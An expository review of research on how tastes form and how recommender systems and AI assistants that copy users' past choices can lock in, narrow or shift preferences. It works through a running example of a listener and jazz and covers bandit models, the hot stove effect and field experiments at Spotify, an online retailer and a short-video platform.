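rₓ = a × s × (p − k) + (1 − a) × (bₓ − b_y) + 1

Here rₓ is the number of copies that each holder of taste x passes on, bₓ and b_y are the benefits of the two tastes, s is the strength of conformism, k is the share at which conformism favours neither taste, and a is the weight of conformism compared with benefits. The formula for y reverses the signs of the two differences. The shares stop changing when conformism offsets the difference in benefits.

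Suppose x is the listener's usual genre, y is jazz, and jazz is better for everyone by 0.2. If a = 0.5, s = 1 and k = 0.5, the usual genre still spreads whenever more than 70% of people already prefer it. A taste can therefore stay popular in a community even though people would be better off with another.

Bowles admits that little of the evidence for his five effects would convince a determined sceptic. He cites a 1965 experiment in which Paul Breer and Edwin Locke gave people different kinds of tasks for less than four hours and found changes in their attitudes on apparently unrelated matters. Carpenter's *Endogenous Social Preferences* (2005) reports a later experiment in which people cared less about others in more anonymous settings, and market competition reduced their concern further. These results show effects within an experiment, which is far from showing a lasting change in someone's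 values.

Institutions may affect how willing people are to try new things. *A theory of markets, institutions, and endogenous preferences* models people's attitudes to risk as resulting from their exposure to market risks. If that is right, the dislike of risk that keeps the listener with her usual genre could come from her past experience.

Bowles counts something as a preference only if it also explains people's behaviour in new situations, because an institution can change what people do without changing what they want. If the listener plays jazz only when it is at the top of the app's home page, her preferences may not have changed, but if she starts putting it on at a friend's house, they probably have.

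### Choosing an outlook

People sometimes try to change their own tastes. Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, model people who choose the worldview by which they judge their experiences. Someone with worldview v who considers adopting v′ asks how good life would then be, and judges it partly by each worldview. If x′ is what she would do under v′, each later period is worth

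(1 − λ) × U(v′, x′) + λ × U(v, x′)

The weight λ is the say that her present worldview has. Bernheim and colleagues call a person with a low λ flexible.

The listener currently rates her usual genre 0.6 and jazz 0.3. Suppose she could adopt the outlook of a jazz lover, who rates them 0.6 and 0.9. Staying as she is gives her 0.6 a session. Changing gives her (1 − λ) × 0.9 + λ × 0.3, or 0.9 − 0.6λ, so she changes if λ is below 0.5. After that, no value of λ would make her go back, because her usual genre is rated 0.6 under both outlooks, less than the 0.9 she now gets from jazz.

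Bernheim and colleagues prove that someone with a high enough λ keeps her outlook if it makes her enjoy her present activity more than any other outlook would. But if another outlook would make everything more enjoyable, including her present activity, she eventually adopts it for any λ below 1, though perhaps in steps. For example, she may adopt part of the jazz lover's outlook while still playing her usual genre, and change what she plays only later.

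It's doubtful that people can often choose their tastes. The listener can decide to take a class in jazz, but she can't simply decide to enjoy it, and Bowles thinks people rarely choose their preferences to achieve a goal. The theory fits better when people choose an attitude, such as whether to hear a difficult piece as a challenge or a nuisance.

### A yardstick that moves

Welfare economists usually judge an outcome by how well it satisfies people's preferences. Von Weizsäcker writes that when the outcome also changes those preferences, this is like measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the table.

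Each of the 20 jazz sessions is worth 0.3 by the listener's original taste, so switching to jazz leaves her 6 worse off in total. Each is worth 0.9 by the taste she ends up with, so switching leaves her 6 better off. She gained 3.9 as she felt it at the time. We can't tell from the arithmetic which of these judgements should count.

The problem doesn't arise for Stigler and Becker. If her deeper taste for appreciation stays the same, 3.9 is the right figure, because it measures the appreciation she actually got. But this makes welfare depend on a stock of skill that nobody observes. It also leads to surprising conclusions, such as Stigler and Becker's claim that heroin users who accurately foresaw the consequences are better off than if someone had prevented them from using it. Few people foresee the course of an addiction that well, and a listener who has never played jazz can hardly predict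 how her liking for it will grow.

Von Weizsäcker lets preferences change and asks whether a person could get from one situation to another by steps that each seem an improvement to her at the time. Suppose there is a crossover style between the listener's usual genre and jazz. At first she rates her usual genre 0.6, the crossover style 0.65 and jazz 0.3, so she would welcome a move to the crossover style but refuse to go straight to jazz. Once she is used to the crossover style, she rates it 0.7 and jazz 0.75, so she welcomes the move to jazz, and with practice her rating of jazz rises to 0.9. If she likes each new style better than the last once she is used to it, there is no such route back, and in this sense jazz is better for her.

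The test would be useless if a chain of improvements could lead her round in a circle. Von Weizsäcker gives a short proof that it can't, for the case where people enjoy a thing most when they are used to it. Call the situations x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, and let U(x₁ | x₀) be how much she enjoys x₁ when she is used to x₀. Then

U(x₀ | x₀) < U(x₁ | x₀) ≤ U(x₁ | x₁) < U(x₂ | x₁) ≤ …

She welcomes each step, which gives the strict inequalities, and getting used to the result never makes it worse. The total keeps rising, so she can't return to where she began.

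Without a common scale for enjoyment, the proof requires more assumptions. Von Weizsäcker shows why with three options. Someone used to A ranks them, from best to worst, B, A, C. Once used to B, she ranks them C, B, A, and once used to C, she ranks them A, C, B. Her preferences are adaptive, yet she goes from A to B to C and back to A, pleased with every move. He rules out such cases by assuming, among other things, that preferences vary continuously over bundles of goods. A listener's weekly mix of music is perhaps close enough to continuous for this assumption, but a choice among three careers isn't.

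Von Weizsäcker also proves that, if there are no circles, a single unchanging ranking shows which situations a person can reach from which others by improvements. For this he assumes that what she ends up consuming doesn't depend on her initial preferences. This is a serious restriction because it excludes cases like the growing-taste example, where the listener stays with whichever genre she starts with, and the Becker–Murphy example, where the two people end up far apart. He discusses such cases without proving theorems about them, and expects that a person will often settle on something better than similar options but not the best available.

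Even where the theorem holds, it isn't obvious that the end of a chain is better than its beginning. *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, Christoph Vanberg's comment on the theory, gives the examples of alcohol and tobacco. A smoker may want each cigarette more than the last, but few non-smokers would choose to start. Von Weizsäcker assumes that people prefer a series of improvements to staying where they are, which seems right for learning the piano but wrong for smoking.

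Vanberg also worries that the ranking could justify force. If jazz is truly better for the listener, someone might conclude that she should be made to listen to it right away, as when a parent makes a child play the piano. The Prussian kings could have defended imposing potatoes on the same grounds. This looks like a misuse of the theory, since the test concerns steps that a person would accept. But von Weizsäcker praises entrepreneurs who introduce products that most people would have rejected beforehand and approve of afterwards, and a streaming service could describe an unrequested week of jazz in those terms.

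Von Weizsäcker (2014) also argues, in *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability*, that institutions can be stable and legitimate only if preferences are adaptive. Vanberg replies that other theories of behaviour might be consistent with some stability too.

Another answer is to stop measuring satisfaction and ask only whether people have the opportunity to choose. Viktor Vanberg calls a view of this sort choice individualism. On this view, nobody has to know which kind of music is better for the listener, as long as she can pick for herself. This avoids measuring her satisfaction by a standard that changes with her tastes, but it gives an assistant little guidance. Jazz has always been in the catalogue, so she could already choose it, and when she asks only for "music" she leaves the choice to the assistant.

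Measures of how much opportunity a person has also usually weight options by people's preferences, to reflect that a catalogue with a hundred varied tracks offers more than one with a thousand near-identical ones. But those preferences may themselves have adapted. *Adaptive Preferences, Self-expression and Preference-based Freedom Rankings* (2024) argues that such rankings can still work if they use a person's all-things-considered preferences, because these still show whether having an option matters for her self-expression. That may hold for options she has thought about, but a listener who has never thought about jazz may have no such preference about it.

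Another article called *Endogenous preferences*, in the journal *Constitutional Political Economy*, criticises Viktor Vanberg for relying too much on giving people information. It calls for outcome freedom, which lets people satisfy their preferences as these evolve, and process freedom, which lets them reflect critically on their preferences and surroundings. To have process freedom, the listener would need some idea of how her listening has shaped her taste, not just a jazz tab in the app.

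### Why choices don't reveal how a taste arose

A listener who keeps choosing jazz may have learned that she likes it, may have formed a habit, or may always have liked it more than other people do. An agent has to distinguish between these explanations to determine whether its recommendations changed her, and her choices alone may not be enough.

In a simple model, two groups of listeners pick either jazz or another genre every evening. In the fixed group, each listener has her own fixed chance of picking jazz, and these chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1. In the habit group, everyone starts with a 1/2 chance of picking jazz, and each choice makes the same choice more likely next time. A listener who has picked jazz k times in n evenings picks it the next evening with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2).

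In the fixed group, the share of listeners who pick jazz on both of the first two evenings is the average of the squared chances, which is 1/3. In the habit group it is 1/2 × 2/3, which is also 1/3. Every possible sequence of choices, however long, has the same probability in both groups, a known result for a model called Pólya's urn. So even with complete records of millions of listeners, no one could tell whether experience had shaped their tastes or their tastes had differed from the start.

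An experiment would distinguish tastes formed by habit from fixed ones. Suppose a researcher plays three sessions of jazz to randomly selected listeners who haven't chosen any music yet. The chance of picking jazz next would rise from 1/2 to 4/5 among listeners whose tastes form by habit, but would stay at 1/2 on average among those whose tastes are fixed.

This doesn't separate habit from learning, since experience matters in both, but timing can help. Ching and colleagues explain that only the number of past experiences matters in the Erdem–Keane model, whereas habit usually depends more on recent ones. Suppose two listeners have each heard ten sessions of jazz and rated them alike, one last month and the other two years ago. If they were learning, they should now be equally keen on jazz, but if it was a habit, the recent listener should be keener. Erdem and Keane found that their learning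 model explained purchases better than a common loyalty measure that gives recent purchases more weight. But people also forget what they have learned, so recent experience matters more under learning too.

Ching and colleagues say that separating learning from habit is a key challenge for the field, and recommend collecting direct data on what consumers experience, perceive and expect. The agent would ask the listener how much she expects to enjoy a session, and afterwards how much she enjoyed it. If she is discovering a settled taste, her expectations will move towards her ratings, while the ratings vary around the same average. If her taste is growing, her ratings will rise, from about 0.3 to about 0.9 in the example. If she plays jazz only because the app now starts with it, neither her expectations nor her ratings need to change. The agent would have to follow the same listeners throughout,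 because average ratings also rise when people who dislike jazz stop playing it.

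## How copying a user's past choices can fix them in place

An agent that can't tell how a listener's taste arose still has to decide what to play. The simplest rule is to play whatever she has asked for most often. Rules like this sometimes fix people in place, which is a common worry about recommenders. Whether that happens depends on how well the listener already knows what she likes and on how listening affects her taste.

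### Copying someone who knows, and someone who is learning

Chan and colleagues study the rule in a model they call the assistive multi-armed bandit, in which a human and a robot face a bandit problem together. Each round has three steps:

1. The human asks for an option, going by the options and rewards she has seen so far.
2. The robot sees her request and picks an option, which may be a different one.
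3. The human receives the reward. The robot never sees it.

In the music case, the listener has all the evidence about what she enjoys, but the assistant makes the final choice.

Suppose jazz pleases her in 9 sessions out of 10 and her usual genre in 6 out of 10, and she knows this. She asks for jazz on most evenings and slips now and then. Copying her most frequent request then works well, and Chan and colleagues put a limit on the expected loss, provided that her slips are independent of one another:

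expected total loss ≤ Σᵢ (μ* − μᵢ) / (√f* − √fᵢ)²

The sum runs over the inferior options, f* is the share of requests that go to the best option, and fᵢ is the share that go to option i. If she asks for jazz on 90% of evenings, the limit is 0.3 / (√0.9 − √0.1)² = 0.75, which amounts to two or three evenings of the wrong genre in total. At 60%, the limit is about 15, or roughly fifty evenings. Chan and colleagues also show that even if her requests aren't independent, the assistant eventually settles on the best option as long as she asks for it most often.

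Now suppose she doesn't know how much she likes jazz, and each evening she asks for the genre with the better average so far. Chan and colleagues call her a greedy learner. They prove that an assistant that copies her can fail for ever, using a case where she already knows the value of one option. Once she asks for her usual genre and the assistant plays it, they will both repeat that choice every evening. She learns nothing new from it, so she makes the same request the next evening, and each request adds to the count the assistant relies on. A long enough record outweighs occasional slips, but it can't correct a greedy learner's mistake because each mistake leads her to repeat it.

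### A listener who gives up too early

The chance of such a failure can be about 20%. Suppose the listener knows that her usual genre pleases her 6 times in 10 and decides to try jazz, which would please her 9 times in 10. With probability 0.1, the first session disappoints her. Jazz then has an average of 0, and she goes back to her usual genre. With probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, the first session pleases her and the second doesn't. The average is then 0.5, which is below 0.6, so she also goes back. In these two cases, which add up to 19%, she gives up on music she would have loved. Longer runs of bad luck account for the rest.

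Each of them loses 0.3 a session from then on. The average loss across all listeners is about 0.06 a session, and it never shrinks.

The assistant didn't cause her to give up on jazz, since she would have done so on her own, but it does confirm the mistake. After a hundred evenings, the record contains one or two requests for jazz and 98 or 99 for her usual genre. An assistant that assumes she knows what she likes will treat this as overwhelming evidence that she prefers her usual genre, although neither of them has learned anything about jazz since the second evening.

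An assistant can also make things worse by preventing chance encounters with other genres. Suppose that without it she would hear jazz about one evening in twenty, on the radio or at a friend's house. If she gave up after one good session and one bad one, a single good session would raise her average to 2/3 and bring her back to jazz, typically after about twenty evenings. If her only session was bad, she would need two good ones, which would take about forty evenings. An assistant that fills every evening with her usual genre removes these chances. This is *lock-in*, where the agent's behaviour keeps her choices where they were even though she would otherwise have moved on.

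An assistant that gives equal weight to every choice in a listener's history is slow to adapt when her taste changes. If she has asked for her usual genre every night for two years, she would have to ask for jazz every night for about two more years before those requests outnumbered the old ones. Few real assistants would override her explicit requests for that long, but a similar count may well determine what plays when she just asks for music.

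Chan and colleagues tested the effect of this mistake in simulations with four options and 50 rounds. They trained assistants on the assumption that the human already knew the best option, then paired them with five kinds of learner. For four of the five, the pair earned less than the learner would have earned alone. A learner that usually picked the option with the best average so far collected nearly 4 fewer rewards than it would have alone, but about 2 more with an assistant that modelled its learning correctly. In a separate test, the researchers inferred the value of each option from a learner's first five choices. For three of the five kinds of learner, the wrong assumption made the estimates worse than they had been before the researchers saw any choices. All these learners were simple computer programs, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that real people's strategies may differ.

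The trap doesn't depend on the details of the example. In *Bandit Social Learning*, Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) give what they believe is the first general proof that always choosing the option with the best average can fail. They model a series of customers who read each other's reviews, but the mathematics is the same for one listener choosing each evening. Suppose she starts with N sessions of each genre. If the two are close in value, the chance that she never returns to the better one falls no faster than 1/√N, so a hundred sessions of each may reduce it only to a tenth of what it was with one. When the gap is large, the guaranteed minimum risk shrinks much faster. A listener with long experience of both genres is therefore unlikely to miss out on 0.3 a session, though she may well settle for a genre that is slightly worse.

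A user who experiments a little can still get stuck on a worse option. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) models people who each make several choices in a row and explore as much as is useful within that short burst. One motivating case is a user who tries several prompts on an AI system and keeps the best result. The model treats a later burst by the same user as a new person's, because people may plan within a session but hardly at all beyond it. Users can get stuck whatever the fixed length of the burst, and the total loss still grows in proportion to time. For example, a listener who tries a few unfamiliar tracks one evening, thinking only of that evening, could still give up on jazz for good.

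A false belief about their own tastes can also keep someone in place. If a listener judges some options by her experience with others, she may wrongly conclude that she dislikes all difficult music. She then sticks to her usual genre, which pleases her exactly as often as that belief predicts, so she never finds evidence against it. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) proves that this can happen whenever there is a "decoy", an option that looks best under a false theory and whose real rewards match that theory's predictions.

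### The hot stove effect

Psychologists and organisation researchers call this mechanism the *hot stove effect*, after a cat that sits on a hot stove lid and, as *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* puts it, may never approach another one, whatever its temperature. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, use the effect to explain why people and organisations seem to dislike risk and change. Anyone who repeats what has worked will be biased against options that first appear worse than they are, and the bias is strongest against new and risky options. The listener who avoids jazz may therefore be reacting to a bad first evening rather than to novelty itself.

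The bias arises because if she overrates jazz, she plays more of it and discovers her mistake, but if she underrates it, she avoids it and doesn't. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that the bias can arise even if she only plays less jazz rather than avoiding it altogether. In the paper's example, an option's true average is 0, and single results vary around it with a standard deviation of 1. A learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the average so far is above 0, but only once more if it isn't. The learner's final average is −0.14 in expectation and falls below 0 about 59% of the time, because the first two results make up two-thirds of it after a bad start but only a sixth after a good one.

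Careful reasoning doesn't fully remove the problem. Denrell proves that people who update by Bayes' rule are right on average, but that under standard assumptions most of them still underrate the option. A few who rate it very highly offset the rest. The bias in simple averages, however, disappears as results accumulate. So an assistant that plays less jazz after a bad start slows the listener's learning but doesn't end it, as stopping jazz altogether would.

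Denrell and March find that slower, less precise learning and a less reliable memory all make people more willing to try new and risky things. An efficient assistant, which remembers every skipped track and reacts at once, has none of these protections. But the protections also make people stick with options that really are poor. Suppose the listener starts out as if she had already enjoyed two sessions of jazz. Her chance of wrongly giving up on it falls from about 20% to under 2%. If jazz would please her only 3 times in 10, the same optimism makes her sit through about two extra sessions before she gives up. That seems a minor drawback for music, though it might not be for a medicine or an investment.

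It is less certain how often people fall into the trap. In experiments by Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *The road not taken*, participants drew balls from two bags with identical contents, after a first phase designed to make one bag look better. The false impression tended to last when participants were trying to avoid a loss, but the researchers found no lasting bias when participants could only win points or win nothing. A dull evening of jazz is closer to winning nothing than to suffering a loss, so real listeners may recover from a bad first session more often than the calculation implies. Vanlooy and colleagues report that earlier experiments mixing gains and losses did find lasting bias, but mainly when both options often gave good results. People who do well with one option have little reason to test the other. The listener is at some risk of this, because she enjoys her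 usual genre more often than not.

### When listening changes the taste

So far the listener's liking for jazz has been fixed. If exposure changes it, the same copying rule can have quite different effects. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, give a simple model. A number μ measures a user's interest in an item, and each time the system shows it,

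chance of a click = 1 / (1 + e^(−μ))

new μ = μ + δ if she clicks, μ − δ if she doesn't

Suppose δ is 0.1. If a listener's interest is 0.5, she clicks 62% of the time, so her interest rises by about 0.02 per showing on average. If another listener's interest starts at −0.5, she clicks 38% of the time, and her interest falls by the same amount. Small initial differences grow, much as they do near the tipping point in Becker and Murphy's model. Jiang and colleagues call interest "degenerate" if it moves arbitrarily far from where it began.

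They also analyse a version without chance, in which

new μ = (1 + k) × μ + b

Here k measures how current interest affects how that interest changes, and b is a constant drift. The table shows two listeners' interest after ten sessions of the same music.

| Response to exposure | Starts at 0.6 | Starts at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Settles (k = −0.2, b = 0.1) | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Doesn't respond (k = 0, b = 0) | 0.60 | 0.40 |
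| Reinforces itself (k = 0.2, b = −0.1) | 1.12 | −0.12 |

The agent behaves the same way in all six cases. Repetition makes the two listeners alike when interest settles, leaves them as they were when interest doesn't respond, and makes them more different when interest reinforces itself. "Freezing" describes only the middle row. To predict what copying will do, an agent designer therefore has to measure how interest responds to exposure.

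Exploration does not reliably stop interests from reinforcing themselves. In simulations with 100 items, of which the system showed five at a time, Jiang and colleagues found that every recommender except a purely random one soon narrowed to about five items. The random one also pushed interests towards extremes, but more slowly. Adding a little randomness to a recommender that knew the user's interests exactly sped up the drift, because it led the system to items that reinforced themselves more strongly. Only larger amounts slowed the drift. Random jazz sessions would correct a mistake for the listener who gave up too early, but they might only start a new habit for someone whose interest reinforces itself.

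Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, model taste as a direction instead of a set of separate numbers. The user's taste p and each item q are arrows of length 1, and their inner product p·q, between −1 and 1, measures how much she likes the item. After she consumes it, her taste becomes

p + η × (p·q) × q, rescaled to length 1

The number η sets how impressionable she is. Her taste turns towards the item if she likes it and away from it if she dislikes it. Suppose η is 0.2 and her liking for jazz starts at 0.3. After ten sessions it is 0.89, and after twenty it is above 0.99. If it starts at −0.3, it falls to −0.89 after ten sessions, so the same playlist can lead two listeners with mild opinions of jazz to opposite extremes.

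Dean and Morgenstern prove that when a user's taste shifts toward the things she likes as she is shown them, an agent can pick any item she likes even slightly and repeat it forever, and her total enjoyment will fall only a limited amount short of what a perfect match would give. We therefore can't tell from high ratings whether the agent learned her existing taste or created a new one.

Copying a user's past choices can also change her taste. In Dean and Morgenstern's model, an agent that repeats the item closest to a listener's taste produces a steady record of choices, but her taste moves towards that item unless the match is already exact. If many users start out near the same item, their tastes all become alike, which Dean and Morgenstern call "mode collapse". To keep a taste where it is, the agent would have to mix several items in suitable proportions. The model leaves out boredom,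 though Dean and Morgenstern cite evidence that users soon tire of very similar recommendations. A bored listener's taste would instead move away from whatever the agent repeated.

### What the freezing argument requires

Put together, the argument that copying freezes a user needs all of the following to be true:

1. With more experience she would choose differently, because she would learn what she likes or because her taste would grow.
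2. She asks for whatever seems best now and doesn't experiment for the sake of later choices.
3. Nearly all her experience comes through the agent.
4. The agent treats her choices as showing what she likes, without allowing for how little she has tried.
5. It supplies the option that looks best on that evidence and never tests another.
6. The options stay much the same, and she doesn't tire of the one she gets.

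Under these conditions, her choices don't change. To blame the agent, one must also show that they would have changed without it, and a greedy learner with no other source of music would have kept making the same choices anyway.

The argument is valid, but a designer can easily make the fifth condition false. Standard bandit methods try uncertain options because the results improve their own later choices. One common method, the upper confidence bound, scores each option by its average result plus a bonus that shrinks with every trial, so an option with one bad result soon gets another chance. Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues prove that if only a fixed share of choosers are optimistic about uncertain options in this way, the long-run loss shrinks about as much as if all of them were, although early losses are higher.

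Other people can also lead someone back to an option they have given up, as when a friend's enthusiasm gets a listener to try jazz again after a bad evening. *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias* (2022) finds that the hot stove effect is strongest in learners who give recent results a lot of weight or who rarely try the option they think is worse, and that following others can counteract it. Following others only helps if they know better, however. In Bowles's model, conformism can just as well preserve an inferior taste.

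Recommenders that use collaborative filtering also draw on other people's choices. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) simulated an online shop using the purchase records of 2,191 Amazon customers. Simulated customers sometimes followed the recommender and sometimes chose for themselves, and the shop regularly retrained the recommender on the results. Individual customers' purchases became more varied, mainly among medium and heavy buyers, while purchases across the whole shop concentrated on fewer items. The set-up may partly explain this, since a fifth of the items that customers could choose for themselves were ones they had never bought. Even so, the simulation shows that a feedback loop can broaden each person's choices while making people more alike.

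A steady supply of new items also helps some recommenders. In simulations by Jiang and colleagues, it stopped the drift for those that kept exploring, but not for those that always picked the user's strongest interests. New tracks won't do much for a listener who sticks to one genre, though, because the genre stays the same. Variety in the situations where she listens may do more. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins point to earlier proofs that greedy choice works well when situations differ enough. If jazz is clearly the best music for dinner parties, she will hear it there without anyone trying to explore, and may find she likes it on other evenings too.

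Finally, the agent can treat the user as a learner. In *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2021), the system's only feedback is whether the user accepts or rejects each recommendation, while she updates her opinion from what she accepts. She rejects an option only when another is clearly better, given how unsure she is of both. Yao and colleagues prove that the system can still find her best option, but the number of recommendations it needs grows in proportion to 1/δ, where δ is the accepted chance of error, instead of log(1/δ) as in the standard problem. Reducing the chance of error from 10% to 1% then takes roughly ten times as many recommendations instead of twice as many. *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* (2022) extends the approach to users whose experience with one item also teaches them about similar ones.

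A greedy listener is harder to help because she rejects jazz after one bad session. But even her short record contains some information. Suppose 30% of listeners would enjoy 9 jazz sessions in 10 and the rest only 3 in 10. About 6% of those who give up after one session would have loved jazz, compared with about 16% of those who give up after two, who must have enjoyed the first. An agent that only counts requests would treat one jazz session and two almost the same in a history of hundreds. An agent that models how she learns would infer that a listener who quits after two sessions is nearly three times as likely to be wrong about jazz as one who quits after one, though both are probably right.

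## What experiments show about narrowing and drift

In theory, copying a listener's past choices can freeze her taste, push it to an extreme or leave it unchanged. Researchers need experiments to find out what happens in practice, and these can measure three outcomes: what a service shows people, what they choose while it is running, and what they value once it is gone. One can change without the others. For example, a streaming service could double the jazz on the listener's home page without her playing any of it, and she could play more of it in the app without any change in her taste. Most experiments measure only the first two, so we know more about how recommenders affect choices than about how they affect tastes.

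### Whether personalisation narrows what people choose

In spring 2019 Spotify ran a two-week experiment on 852,937 paying users in 17 countries, none of whom had ever played a podcast on the service. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports the results. Each user saw a shelf of ten podcasts near the top of the app's home page. For about half of them, a neural network picked the shows using their music history and demographic details. The others saw the shows most popular with people of their gender, age group and country.

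The personalised shelf raised podcast plays by 28.9%, from about 0.08 to 0.10 per user, so most people in both groups played nothing. To measure variety, Holtz and colleagues used Shannon entropy:

entropy = −Σ s_c × ln(s_c)

Here s_c is the share of a user's plays that fall in category c, such as comedy or true crime. Someone who plays only comedy has an entropy of 0, and someone who splits her plays evenly between comedy and true crime has an entropy of 0.69. Among users who played at least one podcast, average entropy was 11.5% lower in the personalised group. On a separate measure, users in that group differed from one another about 6% more. Personalisation seems to have narrowed each person's listening while spreading the audience over a wider range.

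The personalised shelf drew in 36% more listeners, and the extra listeners may have had narrower interests to begin with, so the two groups aren't fully comparable. Holtz and colleagues therefore also estimated the effect on people who would have played a podcast with either shelf, and found a drop of about the same size. Across everyone in the experiment, however, average entropy rises by 21%, because a user who plays nothing scores 0 and the personalised shelf left fewer such users. The drop among listeners is closer to what people usually mean by narrowing, but a company could truthfully report the 21% rise instead.

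Lee and Hosanagar (2017), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, found a different pattern in an online shop. Their data cover 1,138,238 visitors to a large retailer's Canadian website during two weeks in August 2013. When visitors in one group looked at a product, the site also showed them what else people who viewed that product had looked at. A second group saw what the product's buyers had also bought, and a much larger third group saw no recommendations. Both kinds of recommendation concentrated sales on fewer types of product, and purchase-based ones had the stronger effect. Niche products sold more but lost market share, because sales of popular ones grew more. The variety of each person's purchases didn't clearly change.

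A recommender can increase the variety each person consumes while reducing the variety across the group. Holtz and colleagues give the example of four users who each start with a different item, A, B, C or D. If a recommender leads all four to consume both A and B, each person's range doubles while the group's halves. Lee and Hosanagar found signs of this in the purchase records. Recommendations helped shoppers explore new kinds of product, but similar shoppers explored the same ones.

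Lee and Hosanagar's finding about individuals is weak evidence, though. Fewer than 1.5% of visitors bought anything, and most of those bought a single item. They used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when purchases are spread evenly over everything on sale and close to 1 when they fall on very few things. Since nobody buys more than a tiny fraction of what a big shop sells, the average for individuals was about 0.998 in all three groups and could hardly have changed.

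The two experiments also used different control groups. Spotify's control group saw the most popular shows, which tends to make people's choices more alike, so almost any other recommendations would have made listeners differ more. The retailer's control group saw no recommendations. This may be enough to explain why recommendations made Spotify's listeners less alike but the retailer's customers more alike.

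Holtz and colleagues cite a 2020 observational study of Spotify use by Anderson and others. It found that people's listening was more varied when they picked the music themselves, and that those whose listening became more varied over time came to rely less on the algorithm. This fits the idea that recommendations narrow what people listen to, but it would also happen if people who were already becoming more curious started searching for music themselves.

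Two weeks is too short to see what happens when a recommender keeps retraining on choices it has influenced. In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated two years of such retraining, starting from the records of 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 users of the music site Last.fm. The set-up is much like that of the earlier shop simulation by Barlacchi and colleagues, with eight recommenders, monthly retraining and a fixed probability that a user follows a recommendation.

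At the end of the two years, users who followed recommendations more often generally consumed more varied items, especially in music, as in the earlier simulation. But the new paper also tracks users month by month, and finds that average individual variety falls throughout the two years, however likely users are to follow recommendations. It concludes that the apparent gain in variety is an illusion and that the feedback loop steadily narrows what people consume.

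The simulation doesn't support that conclusion, because variety also falls when the probability of following a recommendation is 0. Some of the decline must therefore come from how the simulated users choose for themselves. Two-fifths of the items they consider are ones they have already picked often.

The measure is also a problem because it is a Gini coefficient over only the items a user has consumed. It measures how evenly she spreads her choices but does not measure how many things she has tried. A listener who plays her usual genre ten times scores 0, which counts as perfectly varied. If she swaps one of those plays for jazz, her score rises to 0.4, which counts as less varied.

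The results for the whole population are more convincing. In the Amazon simulation, one recommender raised the Gini coefficient for purchases across the shop from 0.71 when nobody followed it to 0.95 when everybody always did. Three of the eight recommenders more than doubled the overlap between different customers' purchases. For music on Last.fm, the overlap rose by at most 15%, probably because users had far more artists to choose from.

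### A campaign to send people to bed

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on what happens when a recommender learns from a change. It examines a campaign that went wrong, in which one of China's largest short-video platforms tried to get people to watch less at night. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips, mostly under thirty seconds long, telling viewers it was late and they should go to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform added a small bonus to these clips' ranking scores for a random tenth of its users. The bonus applied only between 1 and 5 a.m., and only until a clip had appeared in the user's feed. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others and followed both groups for eight more weeks.

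The campaign raised late-night use by 14.75%. Total use rose by 2.18%, or a little over two minutes a day for someone who spends the typical 1.8 hours on the app. Users who never opened the app at night during the campaign showed no effect, and neither did time spent on live streams, which the video ranking doesn't control.

Only 18.5% of the users with the bonus received a clip, compared with 2.3% of the others, so the effect on those who did was much larger than the average. Luo and colleagues estimated this effect with the method Levitt used for his coin tosses. They estimated that late-night use nearly doubled among people who received a clip because of the bonus, which is a large effect for one short clip in a feed of about 400 videos a day.

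Total use also stayed 0.8% to 1.0% higher for about six weeks after the campaign, and then Luo and colleagues could no longer detect a difference. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

Their explanation is that the platform had been showing some users too little of something they liked, and that the clips exposed the mistake:

1. The recommender underestimates a user's interest in some kind of video, so it rarely shows her any.
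2. Her ordinary behaviour then contains little evidence of the mistake. If the system changes its policy only when the evidence is strong enough, it carries on as before. Luo and colleagues call this the "inaction zone".
3. The bonus puts a video in her feed that the usual ranking would have left out, and she responds to it. This is *forced exploration*.
4. Her response is strong enough to change the policy, so the system goes on showing her related videos after the bonus has ended.

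Here the recommender stopped exploring too soon, like the listener who gave up on jazz after one bad evening.

Luo and colleagues argue that a change in the users alone cannot explain the results, because use stayed higher for weeks and the mix of videos changed well beyond the clips. If the clips had been a novelty, the extra viewing should have centred on them. If they had persuaded people that late-night entertainment was worth staying up for, the effect should have faded along with the message. During the campaign, games rose from 3.92% of the videos in users' feeds to about 4.07%, while the share of videos about books fell by 2.4% of its previous level. Both changes lasted through the following eight weeks. Categories generally gained more if they were already common in the feeds of people who liked celebrity videos.

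It is harder to rule out that the clips worked as advertisements for celebrity culture and everything associated with it. To test this, Luo and colleagues separated what the system showed from how users responded:

videos played = videos shown × share of those videos that the user plays

The comparison group saw 17.5 games videos a day and played 6.5 of them, or 37%. In the campaign week, users with the bonus saw 7.3% more games videos and played 10.0% more, or 38% of those they saw. Most of the extra plays therefore came from showing users more videos. Across all categories, the increase in videos shown was larger for categories closer to celebrity content, but the increase in the share played had no clear relation to that closeness. Users became slightly more likely to play videos in almost every category, whereas an advertisement should have made them keener on the related categories in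 particular. Luo and colleagues take this to mean that the system had become better at picking videos within each category.

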